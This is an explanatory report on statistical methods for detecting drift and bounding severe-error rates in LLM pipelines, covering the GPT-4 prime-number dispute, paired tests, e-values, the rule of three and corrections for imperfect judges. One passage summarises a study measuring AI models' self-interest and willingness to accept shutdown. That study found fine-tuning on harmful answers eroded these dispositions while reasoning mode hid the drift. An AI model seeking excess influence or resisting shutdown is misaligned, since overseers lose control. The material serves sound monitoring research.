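Suppose the cardiology pipeline used to give 170 beats per minute as the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode and now gives 175. If the model still answers 170 when given the stored passages, the likely cause is the search or the library, and replacing the model would not help.

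A judge that runs on someone else's server is hard to keep unchanged. One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable during the study because its provider had classed it as a legacy model. A team can avoid this problem by using a judge with downloadable weights. Otherwise, it can have the judge rescore some stored answers at every test. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. A fact-checking team should include plenty of known errors among the stored answers, because it can't tell from correct answers alone whether the judge has begun to miss errors.

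### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A poorly chosen regression set can mislead even when the change is real, as a well-known 2023 dispute shows. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to identify whether a number was prime. In the study's first version, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

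Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. A test made only of primes therefore made the March version look nearly perfect and the June version look like a total failure.

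Chen and colleagues revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, which seems to contradict the reply. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30, whereas the revised test drew composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called all numbers with those endings composite and the rest prime would score about 84%. GPT-4 could therefore have earned its March score without being able to test for primes, though it may not have worked this way.

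However, GPT-4's behaviour had changed. The prompt asked it to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour, and accept that a change in behaviour alone can break a product built on the model. The June version was worse for a team whose prompt depends on written reasoning, regardless of its capabilities.

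Scoring rules can also reverse a result. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text before scoring, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%.

If every claim in a fact checker's regression set is supported by the source, a checker that starts to accept everything will score 100%. The set therefore needs both supported and unsupported claims, with separate figures for the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

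### Comparing a model with itself

Before blaming a difference on an update, the team needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Wording varies a lot even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness from word choice. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts at this setting, and the results correspond to about seven different answers in 30 runs for GPT-4o mini and about three for Llama 3.1 8B. Many of these differences would be harmless paraphrases, so a test that counts any change in text as drift would constantly raise false alarms.

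Chen and colleagues made a more useful comparison by giving the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers on the second run, and the June version changed 7.0%. But 27% of answers differed between the two versions, far more than chance would explain.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes this comparison the first part of a complete method. He measured dispositions such as self-interest (seeking more resources or influence than the task needs) and willingness to accept shutdown. His percentages therefore don't apply to a review pipeline for factual errors, but most of his design does.

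Each version of a model answered every question twice. Across 40 versions, the two sets of answers on self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed between them. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the 5% error rate expected of a sound test.

Kaplan then induced changes of known size by training copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell steadily as the share of harmful training answers grew.

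| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning off | Change with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

The test could clearly detect drift, but most of the drift didn't show in the answers when reasoning was on. A regression test should therefore use the same reasoning setting each time. If users can switch reasoning off, the team should test that setting separately.

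Each answer from one version was also paired with the other version's answer to the same question. Kaplan asked 30 questions about self-interest in six wordings each. He treated the 30 questions, rather than the 180 wordings, as the independent units, because answers to different wordings of a question tend to agree. Treating the wordings as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of three. A team that tests one guideline threshold with ten similar questions faces the same problem.

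The last part of the method is calculating how large a change the test could miss. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, but 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. Halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as many questions.

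When a test detects no drift, Kaplan also reports how far the 90% interval extends from zero. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers showed no detectable drift, and a change of more than 2.9 points was unlikely. With reasoning off, the model trained on 25% harmful answers also showed no detectable drift, but its interval extended to a fall of 9.2 points. Reporting only "no significant change" would make these two results look equally reassuring.

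A team checking facts could replace the current guideline with an outdated edition for a chosen share of questions, then see whether the test detects the extra errors. Severe errors are usually much rarer than the behaviours Kaplan measured, so detecting a rise in them takes far more questions.

Kaplan's argument that a frozen judge's biases cancel out because they affect both versions equally is only partly true of fact checking. A constant tendency to flag correct claims largely cancels, but a judge that catches half of all errors and raises no false alarms will detect only half of any increase. If the new errors are all of a kind that the judge accepts, it will miss the increase entirely. Kaplan also tested only two small open models that he had altered himself, so his study doesn't show how well the method detects a provider's updates.

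### A paired test on 200 questions

Suppose a team reruns 200 questions after an update. Six answers that were right are now wrong, one that was wrong is now right, and the other 193 have the same verdict as before. If the update made no difference, each of the seven changes was equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. Exactly six of the seven can be new errors in seven ways, and all seven can be in one way. Doubling the total to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives the exact two-sided p-value:

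p = 2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in one in eight such cases, so the evidence of drift is weak. If there had been six new errors and no corrections, p would have been 0.031.

A p-value of 0.125 doesn't show that the update is safe, either. The error rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from no change to a rise of 5 points. Pairing made this interval much narrower. If the totals were 10 errors before and 15 after, treating them as results from two unrelated sets of questions would nearly double the margin of error.

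Someone should also read the six new errors, whatever the p-value. If one of them is an answer advising a doctor to continue a drug when the patient's kidney function makes it dangerous, and the error recurs when the team reruns the question, that is reason enough to hold back the update.

### Trials with real updates

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied negative flips, which are answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 named the howler monkey. Five updates within model families raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. Yet on one set of programming problems, after each update the new model failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old model had solved. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that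 would predict these flips, such as the new model's confidence, but none worked best across all tasks and updates, so teams still need to rerun their own questions after an update.

The 2023 study of GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell by 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of the answers could therefore have gone from right to wrong, with corrections to other answers partly offsetting the loss.

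In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) used repeated runs to separate real changes from noise. Four small models each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. By Cacioli's measure, Llama 3.1 was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Among questions where Cacioli could detect a change, performance got worse on balance in physics and improved in law, economics and psychology. A team using the model for physics would have had good reason to reject the update despite its higher average accuracy.

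Single runs were unreliable for detecting these changes. One run of each version suggested a change on 329 questions, but 83 of those had no reliable change over ten runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably.

Some of the "reliable" changes are probably noise as well. Cacioli applied one margin of error to all questions, and by the published figures, a shift of two correct answers in ten counted as reliable for the Llama pair. A question that an unchanged model gets right half the time would shift by at least that much in about half of all comparisons. But most of the changes were larger, with a median of five answers in ten, and a shift that large would happen by chance only about 4% of the time on such a question. The trial covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and more than half of the questions were always answered correctly or always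 answered incorrectly in both versions, so the proportions may differ for larger models.

Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026), in *PRISM*, evaluated a regression-testing system in business use. They work for Yellow.ai, which sells the customer service platform involved. The system used simulated conversations to retest 35 customer service agents every day for three weeks. Of 735 daily runs, 728 found no failures. The other seven, spread over four agents, led to automatic repairs of the agents' instructions within 24 hours.

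Chaitanya and Gundakaram attribute the seven failures to drift, but they had no same-model comparison. The system ran about 38,000 tests, an average of 52 per agent, so a random failure in one of every 5,500 tests would account for all seven. If the failures were random, the repairs changed instructions that had nothing wrong with them. GPT-4.1 both played the agents and judged them, and the tests checked for procedural mistakes such as skipping an identity check, so the trial provides little evidence about factual errors.

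The trial by Chishti and colleagues has the same weakness on a smaller scale. They ran 25 prompts by hand, three to five times each, on seven Claude models. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which they took as a sign that the provider had made an unannounced change. But elsewhere in the trial, identical prompts produced output that passed in one run and failed in another, so random variation is at least as likely an explanation. They acknowledge that they set their pass marks by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many runs are enough.

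### Testing again and again

Frequent testing creates false alarms of its own. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A team that tests every working day for a month, or tests 20 categories of question in a single day, will therefore probably have at least one false alarm. Lowering the threshold for each test to 0.25% brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. But this makes each test less sensitive and requires the team to fix the number of tests in advance, which makes little sense for monitoring with no planned end.

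Alternatively, the team can accumulate evidence in a running score, called an e-value, and check it as often as it likes. In a simple version for paired tests, the score starts at 1. Every new error multiplies it by 1.5, and every correction multiplies it by 0.5. If nothing has changed, errors and corrections are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the score doesn't tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many rounds the team runs. If the first round gives the result from the 200-question example, the score might develop as follows.

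| Round | New errors | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 32.4 |

No single round is convincing, but the score passes 20 in the third and triggers the alarm. The 5% limit holds only if the team compares each round with a separate stored run of the old version. If the team reused the same stored answers, any answer the old version had got right by luck could count as a new error in every round.

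Leshin and colleagues built Stability Monitor, which uses e-values to test a provider's model for drift. It first collects a baseline of 800 very short responses to a fixed set of prompts and converts them into lists of numbers that represent their content. Every few hours it collects a new set of responses and measures its distance from the baseline. To get a p-value, it mixes the two sets, splits them again at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large. It accumulates the evidence from successive p-values as e-values. When the total crosses a threshold, the system raises an alarm and makes the latest set its new baseline.

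Leshin and colleagues tested the system by secretly changing the model family, version, numerical precision, serving software or temperature during hourly checks. The system caught four of the five changes at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In real use, one company's copy of the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm at nearly every check in November 2025, while the copy run by the model's developer triggered none.

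Cost limits how often a team can run checks like these. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier alternatives, because it uses prompts for which two possible next words are almost equally likely. A slight change in the model can change which word is more likely. The researchers ran the method on 131 live services.

Both systems detect any change in output, including harmless rewording, and neither checks whether the answers are true. An alarm is therefore a reason to run the regression set, which can show whether errors have increased. Stability Monitor resets its baseline after each alarm, so the team should keep comparing new results with those from the version it first approved.

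## What a small test with no failures shows

A pipeline that hasn't drifted may still release severe errors, so a team also needs to know how often it does. Suppose reviewers read 100 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no severe errors. The true rate of severe errors could still be 1%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain none 37% of the time.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial records no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives guidance on combining study results, warns that finding no cases doesn't prove a treatment harmless. It advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The calculations below deal only with the number of answers, and assume that whoever marks them recognises every severe error.

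### The exact bound and the rule of three

If a share p of accepted answers is severely wrong and the n answers in a test are independent, the chance that none of them contains a severe error is (1 − p)^n. The exact upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of 100 answers finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would find no failures. For n answers, the bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

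| Clean answers | Exact bound | Rule of three | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many answers. At five minutes per answer, a physician would need about 250 hours to read 2,995 of them. One severe error in 100 answers raises the bound from 3.0% to 4.7%. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 answers if none contains a severe error and 473 if one does.

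Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at the top. For 100 clean answers, its upper limit is 3.6%. Either figure is acceptable if the team says which one it used.

Each group of questions has its own bound. If 300 clean answers are split equally among ten medical specialties, the bound is 1.0% overall but 9.5% for each specialty, which has only 30 answers. The bound is also an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators tell drug companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is.

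A clean test of 520 prompts still gives strong evidence about common failures, but almost none about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean test should shift belief between two possible failure rates, one half the other. The paper covers tests that use prompts meant to draw harmful responses from a model, but the same arithmetic applies to severe errors. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

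### Withheld answers don't count

Suppose a team asks its pipeline 100 questions. The pipeline withholds 30 answers and releases 70, none severely wrong. The bound on the error rate among released answers is 1 − 0.05^(1/70), or 4.2%. It uses only the 70 released answers because the withheld ones provide no information about how often released answers are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) states formally that, given the number of released answers, the errors among them follow the same distribution as in a test of that many answers.

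A reader who has received an answer needs the 4.2% bound, which is the upper limit on the error rate among the 70 accepted answers. Using all 100 questions would give 3.0%, which is the upper limit on the share of questions that lead to a wrong released answer. At 70% coverage, a team needs roughly 430 questions to get the 299 accepted answers required for a bound below 1%.

A test of 70 accepted answers would also miss many unsafe pipelines. In the earlier example of a checker that catches 90% of severe errors, 0.58% of accepted answers were severely wrong. That pipeline would pass the test two times out of three.

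The calculation assumes that the team set its acceptance threshold before the test. If it tries ten thresholds on the same answers and keeps the one that releases the most while still looking safe, it has ten chances to pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee then divides the permitted 5% among the ten thresholds, and 70 clean answers give a bound of 7.3%. The team also has to choose the ten candidates before it sees any results. The algorithm printed in the paper omits this correction. It tries every score in the data as a threshold and allows the full 5% each time, so a team that copies it doesn't get the guarantee that the theorem proves.

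A simpler solution is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and test it on another. A team also needs new questions after making repairs. If it fixes each failure and reruns the same 300 questions until all pass, the final run does not support a bound of 1.0%.

### No fabrications in 100 cardiology claims

Masimov and colleagues report that a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims and found five errors but no fabricated clinical content. The sample was stratified. The physician read all 11 claims that a second model had disputed but only 89 of the other 289, so the 3.0% upper bound on fabrications for a simple random sample does not directly apply.

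Undisputed claims made up 96% of the 300, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 89. Finding no fabrications in 89 claims puts an upper bound of 3.3% on the fabrication rate among undisputed claims. The highest overall rate compatible with the result is therefore 289/300 × 3.3%, or 3.2%. This happens to equal the estimated rate of errors of all kinds among accepted claims.

The pipeline accepted about 7.4 claims per answer, so a 3.2% rate would mean roughly one fabrication for every four answers. The claims were not fully independent, since the same mistake can recur in several answers, so the true bound is probably a little higher.

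Masimov and colleagues conclude that the generator misremembers guidelines rather than inventing content. Five errors that the checker missed are weak evidence for this. Of the 59 distinct errors the checker caught, six cited part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain. If such fabrications were equally common among the errors it missed, a sample of five would contain none 58% of the time.

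### Why repeated answers add little

A team with only 30 test questions might run each one ten times and count 300 clean answers. But a pipeline that handles a question correctly once will probably do so again. The earlier formula for a panel's effective votes applies here too. If m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between results for the same question, the 300 answers are worth:

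effective number = 300 / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 300 / 5.5, or about 55 independent answers, where the denominator is called the design effect. Running each question 100 times would raise the effective number only to 59, and more repeats could never raise it above 60.

Measured correlations vary a good deal. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models that draw on sources name individual people, uses 2,400 answers to 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones. Repeated verdicts can be even more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

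Different questions based on the same source cause the same problem. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small model on school mathematics problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws of problems was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Tasks from the same software project were much less alike, typically with a correlation of 0.034, so a team should measure the correlation among its own questions.

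*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the same effect in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one test, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing about nine tenths of the questions.

The effective number is useful for planning, but Kaur warns against putting it into the exact bound, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each question has its own failure rate. If the correlation is 0.5 and the average failure rate is p, the chance that ten answers to one question are all clean is:

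(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/10)

Raising this to the 30th power, for the 30 questions, and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives the bound in the second row below.

| How the team treats 300 clean answers to 30 questions | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| As 300 independent answers | 1.0% |
| With a beta-binomial model and a correlation of 0.5 | 3.4% |
| As 55 independent answers | 5.3% |
| As 30 independent questions | 9.5% |

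Choosing between these rows is hard because every verdict in a test with no failures is the same, so the test gives no information about the correlation. The team has to estimate the correlation from other data, such as an earlier version's errors, but severe errors may cluster more than minor ones. Counting only the 30 questions is safe whatever the correlation, as long as the questions are independent of each other. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, also favours explicit models, which can separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is.

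Published results don't always make the unit of counting clear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Because the model answered each prompt five times, the 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% describes prompts, while users receive single responses. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. A conversation in which each question depends on the previous answer is also a single trial, even if an expert spends 100 turns trying to provoke one failure.

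Rerunning the same questions is still useful for finding intermittent failures, since the cardiology checker caught many errors in only one run of three. But if a team can mark only 300 answers and wants the lowest bound, 300 different questions are the better choice.

### Intervals that fail at zero

The usual 95% interval for a failure rate relies on the normal approximation, which treats the observed rate as if it varied in a bell curve around the true one:

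observed rate ± 1.96 × √[observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n]

With no failures, the observed rate is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether the test had ten answers or 10,000. Bootstrapping, which resamples the test results many times, gives the same interval because no resample contains a failure. Miller's correction for grouped questions doesn't help either, because it measures how far the results differ from their average, and here they are all the same.

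*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared the alternatives on simulated tests with true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on average. Coverage is much worse when the true failure rate is near zero, because tests with no failures are common there and their intervals always miss the true rate.

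Three other methods give sensible results. The exact method, also known as Clopper-Pearson, leads to the rule of three. The Wilson method uses the normal curve differently, to find the true rates that would make the observed result unsurprising. With no failures, its one-sided 95% bound is 2.71/(n + 2.71). The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a description of which rates were plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the bound equals the exact bound for a test with one extra clean answer. The table also includes the Hoeffding bound, a simpler formula that Dong and Shinnou offer as an alternative to the exact bound.

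| Upper bound with no failures | 30 answers | 100 answers | 300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson | 8.3% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 9.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Exact | 9.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Hoeffding | 22.3% | 12.2% | 7.1% |

When a test finds no severe errors, the exact bound is the best choice. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian method because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary, but here the exact bound is at most about a percentage point higher. It falls below the true rate no more than 5% of the time, while the Wilson bound can do so more often. If the true rate is 2.7%, a test of 100 answers finds no severe errors 6.5% of the time, and the Wilson bound is then 2.6%, which is too low.

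The Bayesian result is easier to interpret because it gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.9%. But that probability depends on the prior, so a team could justify a bound below 2.9% by assuming that its pipeline is good, which is what the test was supposed to find out. The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage when questions are grouped. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size.

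Miller recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. For severe errors, however, its accuracy depends more on the number of failures than on the number of questions. If one answer in 1,000 is severely wrong, a test of 1,000 answers has no failures 37% of the time, and the normal interval then again has zero width.

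### Sample sizes for detecting a rise

Limiting the failure rate of one version takes far fewer answers than showing that a new version is worse. Suppose the severe error rate doubles from 1% to 2% after an update. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. When each version answers its own set of questions, Miller's sample-size formula becomes:

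n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The team needs about 2,300 answers from each version to detect the doubling. With 300 from each, it would detect the doubling less than a fifth of the time. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 from each. A paired test on the same questions usually needs fewer answers.

Improvements are just as hard to demonstrate. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per version. None of the eight public test suites Kaur examined had at least an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, and the largest, with 2,100 prompts, had a 59% chance. A developer who tests a few hundred prompts and reports that an update has halved a 1% failure rate has probably not shown it.

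Before committing to a test that allows no failures, a team should also check how likely its pipeline is to pass. It takes 299 answers without a failure to show a rate below 1%. A pipeline with a true rate of 0.5% meets that target, but it would produce 299 such answers only 22% of the time, so it would usually fail the test. To pass four times out of five, its true rate would have to be below about one in 1,300. A larger test that permits a few failures gives an adequate pipeline a better chance of passing.

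### Deliberately hard questions

Since random questions reveal so few failures, teams often write questions they expect the pipeline to fail on. This finds errors sooner, but the failure rate on these questions doesn't measure the failure rate in normal use.

Suppose one in ten user questions asks for a numerical threshold, and thresholds are the pipeline's main weakness. The team tests 150 threshold questions and 50 others, and finds six severe errors, all in answers about thresholds. A random sample of 200 questions would have included only about 20 on thresholds, and would probably have produced one severe error or none. But the test's 3% error rate (6 out of 200) is far above the rate users would experience.

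The team corrects for its choice of questions by multiplying each failure by P/Q, where P is that kind of question's share in use and Q is its share in the test. For threshold questions the weight is 10%/75%, or 0.133, so the six failures give an estimated overall rate of 6 × 0.133 / 200 = 0.4%. For other questions the weight is 90%/25%, or 3.6, so a single severe error among those 50 answers would have raised the estimate to 2.2%. Even with no errors, 50 answers are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8% on these questions, which make up 90% of use. The test therefore gives a good estimate for thresholds but a poor one for the pipeline as a whole.

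Testing can take far fewer runs when a program can generate the questions and the frequency of each kind is known exactly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, produced about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. On one problem, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a fraction was 2/7. The researchers' program used early failures to identify the values that caused trouble, tested those more often, and reweighted the results to compensate. It also kept some random questions so that no single failure would have an enormous weight. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. In another case, the reduction was less than fourfold.

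Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to study. The method needs failures to learn from, so it offers little help to a team that has seen none. Kim and colleagues also chose the distribution of questions themselves, but a hospital can only estimate from its records what doctors will ask.

Other researchers sample rare outputs instead of hard questions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), reweighted estimates from 1,000 samples closely matched ordinary estimates from 10,000 for most of the harmful requests tested. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a way to make a model fail more often, then infer the original model's failure rate. One batch of 1,024 outputs from an altered model contained 124 failures. But reweighting such a batch misses failures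 that the original model produces but the altered one rarely does, and the estimate becomes unstable when a few failures carry most of the weight.

Kaur points out that a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use unless something connects the test questions to the real ones. If a team writes 300 hard questions about thresholds but the pipeline's severe errors concern drug interactions, the test can show no failures while those errors continue to reach readers. The team can keep the hard questions in its regression set, which is meant to find failures, and estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample of users' questions.

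## Counting failures with an imperfect judge

To show that fewer than one accepted answer in 1,000 is severely wrong, a physician would have to read about 3,000 accepted answers and find no severe errors, which would take some 250 hours. A language model can score that many at far lower cost, so teams often use one as the judge. But a judge misses some errors and flags some correct answers, so the share it flags is not the true error rate.

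### When the checker marks its own work

The checker that released the answers is the worst choice of judge, because every released answer has already passed it. If it gives the same verdicts again, it will find no failures, however many errors it let through. The cardiology pipeline's reported error rate of 1.7% had this flaw. A language model may change some verdicts on a second run, but this reveals only errors that it catches some of the time.

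A separate judge can catch some of the errors the checker missed, especially if it comes from another developer or examines different evidence. But models share many errors, so the judge will miss some of them too. The team therefore needs people to mark a random sample of accepted answers without seeing either model's verdict, since reviewers may read an answer less critically if they know a checker has approved it.

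The sample should come from accepted answers rather than raw ones. The checker has already removed most of the obvious errors from accepted answers, so the judge is likely to catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Let t be the true share of accepted answers that are severely wrong, c the judge's catch rate and f its false alarm rate. The judge flags a share c of the wrong answers and a share f of the others, which adds up to c·t + f·(1 − t). Rearranging gives:

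flagged rate = f + (c − f)·t

t = (flagged rate − f) / (c − f)

If a judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, and it flags 6% of answers overall, the true error rate is (6% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or about 1.3%. In a test of 1,000 answers, about 13 are wrong, and the judge flags about 11 of those along with about 49 correct answers.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model judges and shows that an uncorrected score can be too high or too low. For the judge in this example, the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%.

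A judge that misses some failures and never raises false alarms understates every failure rate. If it catches 40% of failures and flags none of 300 answers, the upper confidence bound on the flagged rate is 1.0%, and the bound on the true rate is 1.0% / 0.4, or about 2.5%. This assumes that the team knows the catch rate exactly. Estimates of the cardiology checker's catch rate ranged from 23%, which would put the bound at 4.3%, to 75%, which would put it at 1.3%.

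### Uncertainty about the judge

People have to label some answers to measure c and f, and a small number of labels leaves both uncertain. If the judge scores N answers, and people have labelled n₁ wrong answers and n₀ correct ones, the formula used by Lee and colleagues gives this standard error for the corrected rate, where R is the flagged rate:

√[R(1 − R)/N + t²·c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − t)²·f(1 − f)/n₀] / (c − f)

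With 10,000 judge scores, 100 labelled wrong answers and 100 labelled correct ones, the standard error in the example is 2.9 percentage points, and the estimate of 1.3% has a 95% interval from zero to about 7%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so scoring more answers with the judge would hardly reduce it. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the human labels gives about eight correct answers for every wrong one in this case, which reduces the standard error to 2.2 points with the same 200 labels.

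*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and acknowledge that this assumes the rates are constant across all of them. Three false alarms in 94 are also compatible with a false alarm rate from 0.7% to 9%.

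Assuming constant rates is especially risky when a team compares two versions of a pipeline. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to the same exam questions. In biology, Mistral Large's catch rate minus its false alarm rate (c − f) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of rates, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The correction divides by c − f, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the shared rates and the true ones. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction did worse than no correction at all. A team that updates its generator should therefore measure the judge's rates again on the new version's answers.

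### A test for certifying a failure rate

Sometimes a team needs only to show that the failure rate is below a tolerance. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses a few human labels and many judge scores. The test is meant to limit the chance (usually to 5%) of certifying a system whose failure rate is at or above the tolerance.

The team first chooses the tolerance T. People then label a small random sample, and the judge scores the same answers, which gives estimates of c and f. Next, the team converts the tolerance into the flagged rate that the judge would produce if the true rate were exactly T:

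F = f + (c − f)·T

The judge scores a separate, much larger set of N answers. The team certifies the system if the flagged rate in that set is below this threshold:

F − 1.645 × √[F(1 − F)/N + T²·c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − T)²·f(1 − f)/n₀]

The subtracted term is a safety margin. It is larger when the team has few human labels, because the estimates of c and f could then be far from their true values.

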